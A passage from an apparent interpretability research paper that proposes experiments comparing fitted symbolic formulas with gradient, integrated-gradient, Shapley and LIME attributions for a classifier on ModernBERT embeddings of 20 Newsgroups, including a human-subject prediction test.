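Comparing formulas with attribution methods requires a teacher whose logits depend on interactions between inputs. If the teacher is a linear probe on standardised coordinates, and the coordinates are treated as independent, the Shapley value of d_j is its weight times its value, w_j × d_j. The weights already give the exact effect of every change, so a formula could offer only a shorter approximation.

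A small network trained on ModernBERT embeddings of 20 Newsgroups would be a better teacher, provided that it classified posts more accurately than a linear probe. The experiment could then have four stages:

1. Fit formulas to the network's centred logits and measure their fidelity on held-out posts. As a control, fit weighted sums that use the same number of coordinates.
2. Compute gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME weights for the network on those posts. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) shows how to calculate integrated gradients for an intermediate layer, so the scores can apply to embedding coordinates as well as words.
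3. Replace one, two or ten coordinates with values from another post, forecast the network's new logits from each explanation, and compare the errors.
4. Delete words and run the encoder again. Compare the change in the network's logits with forecasts from two sets of word scores, one traced back from the network and the other from the formula.

The third stage repeats the test in the table for z, but with a real network. If the formulas have captured the right interactions, they should give better forecasts than the attribution scores when several coordinates change at once. If their fidelity is too low, the attribution scores could still give better forecasts. Comparing the formulas with the weighted sums would show how much of any advantage comes from the genetic search. Swapping coordinates can create embeddings that no text would produce, so the fourth stage checks whether the results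 hold for real inputs.

A further test should involve people, since a computer's accurate forecasts don't show that anyone can use the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with human subjects on tasks such as choosing between two models and identifying why a classifier was untrustworthy. Researchers could give one group a formula and another group attribution scores, then ask both to predict how the network will respond to edited posts. They should also time each answer, because a formula with 43 operations, the average for 20 Newsgroups, might allow correct predictions that few people would have the patience to work out.
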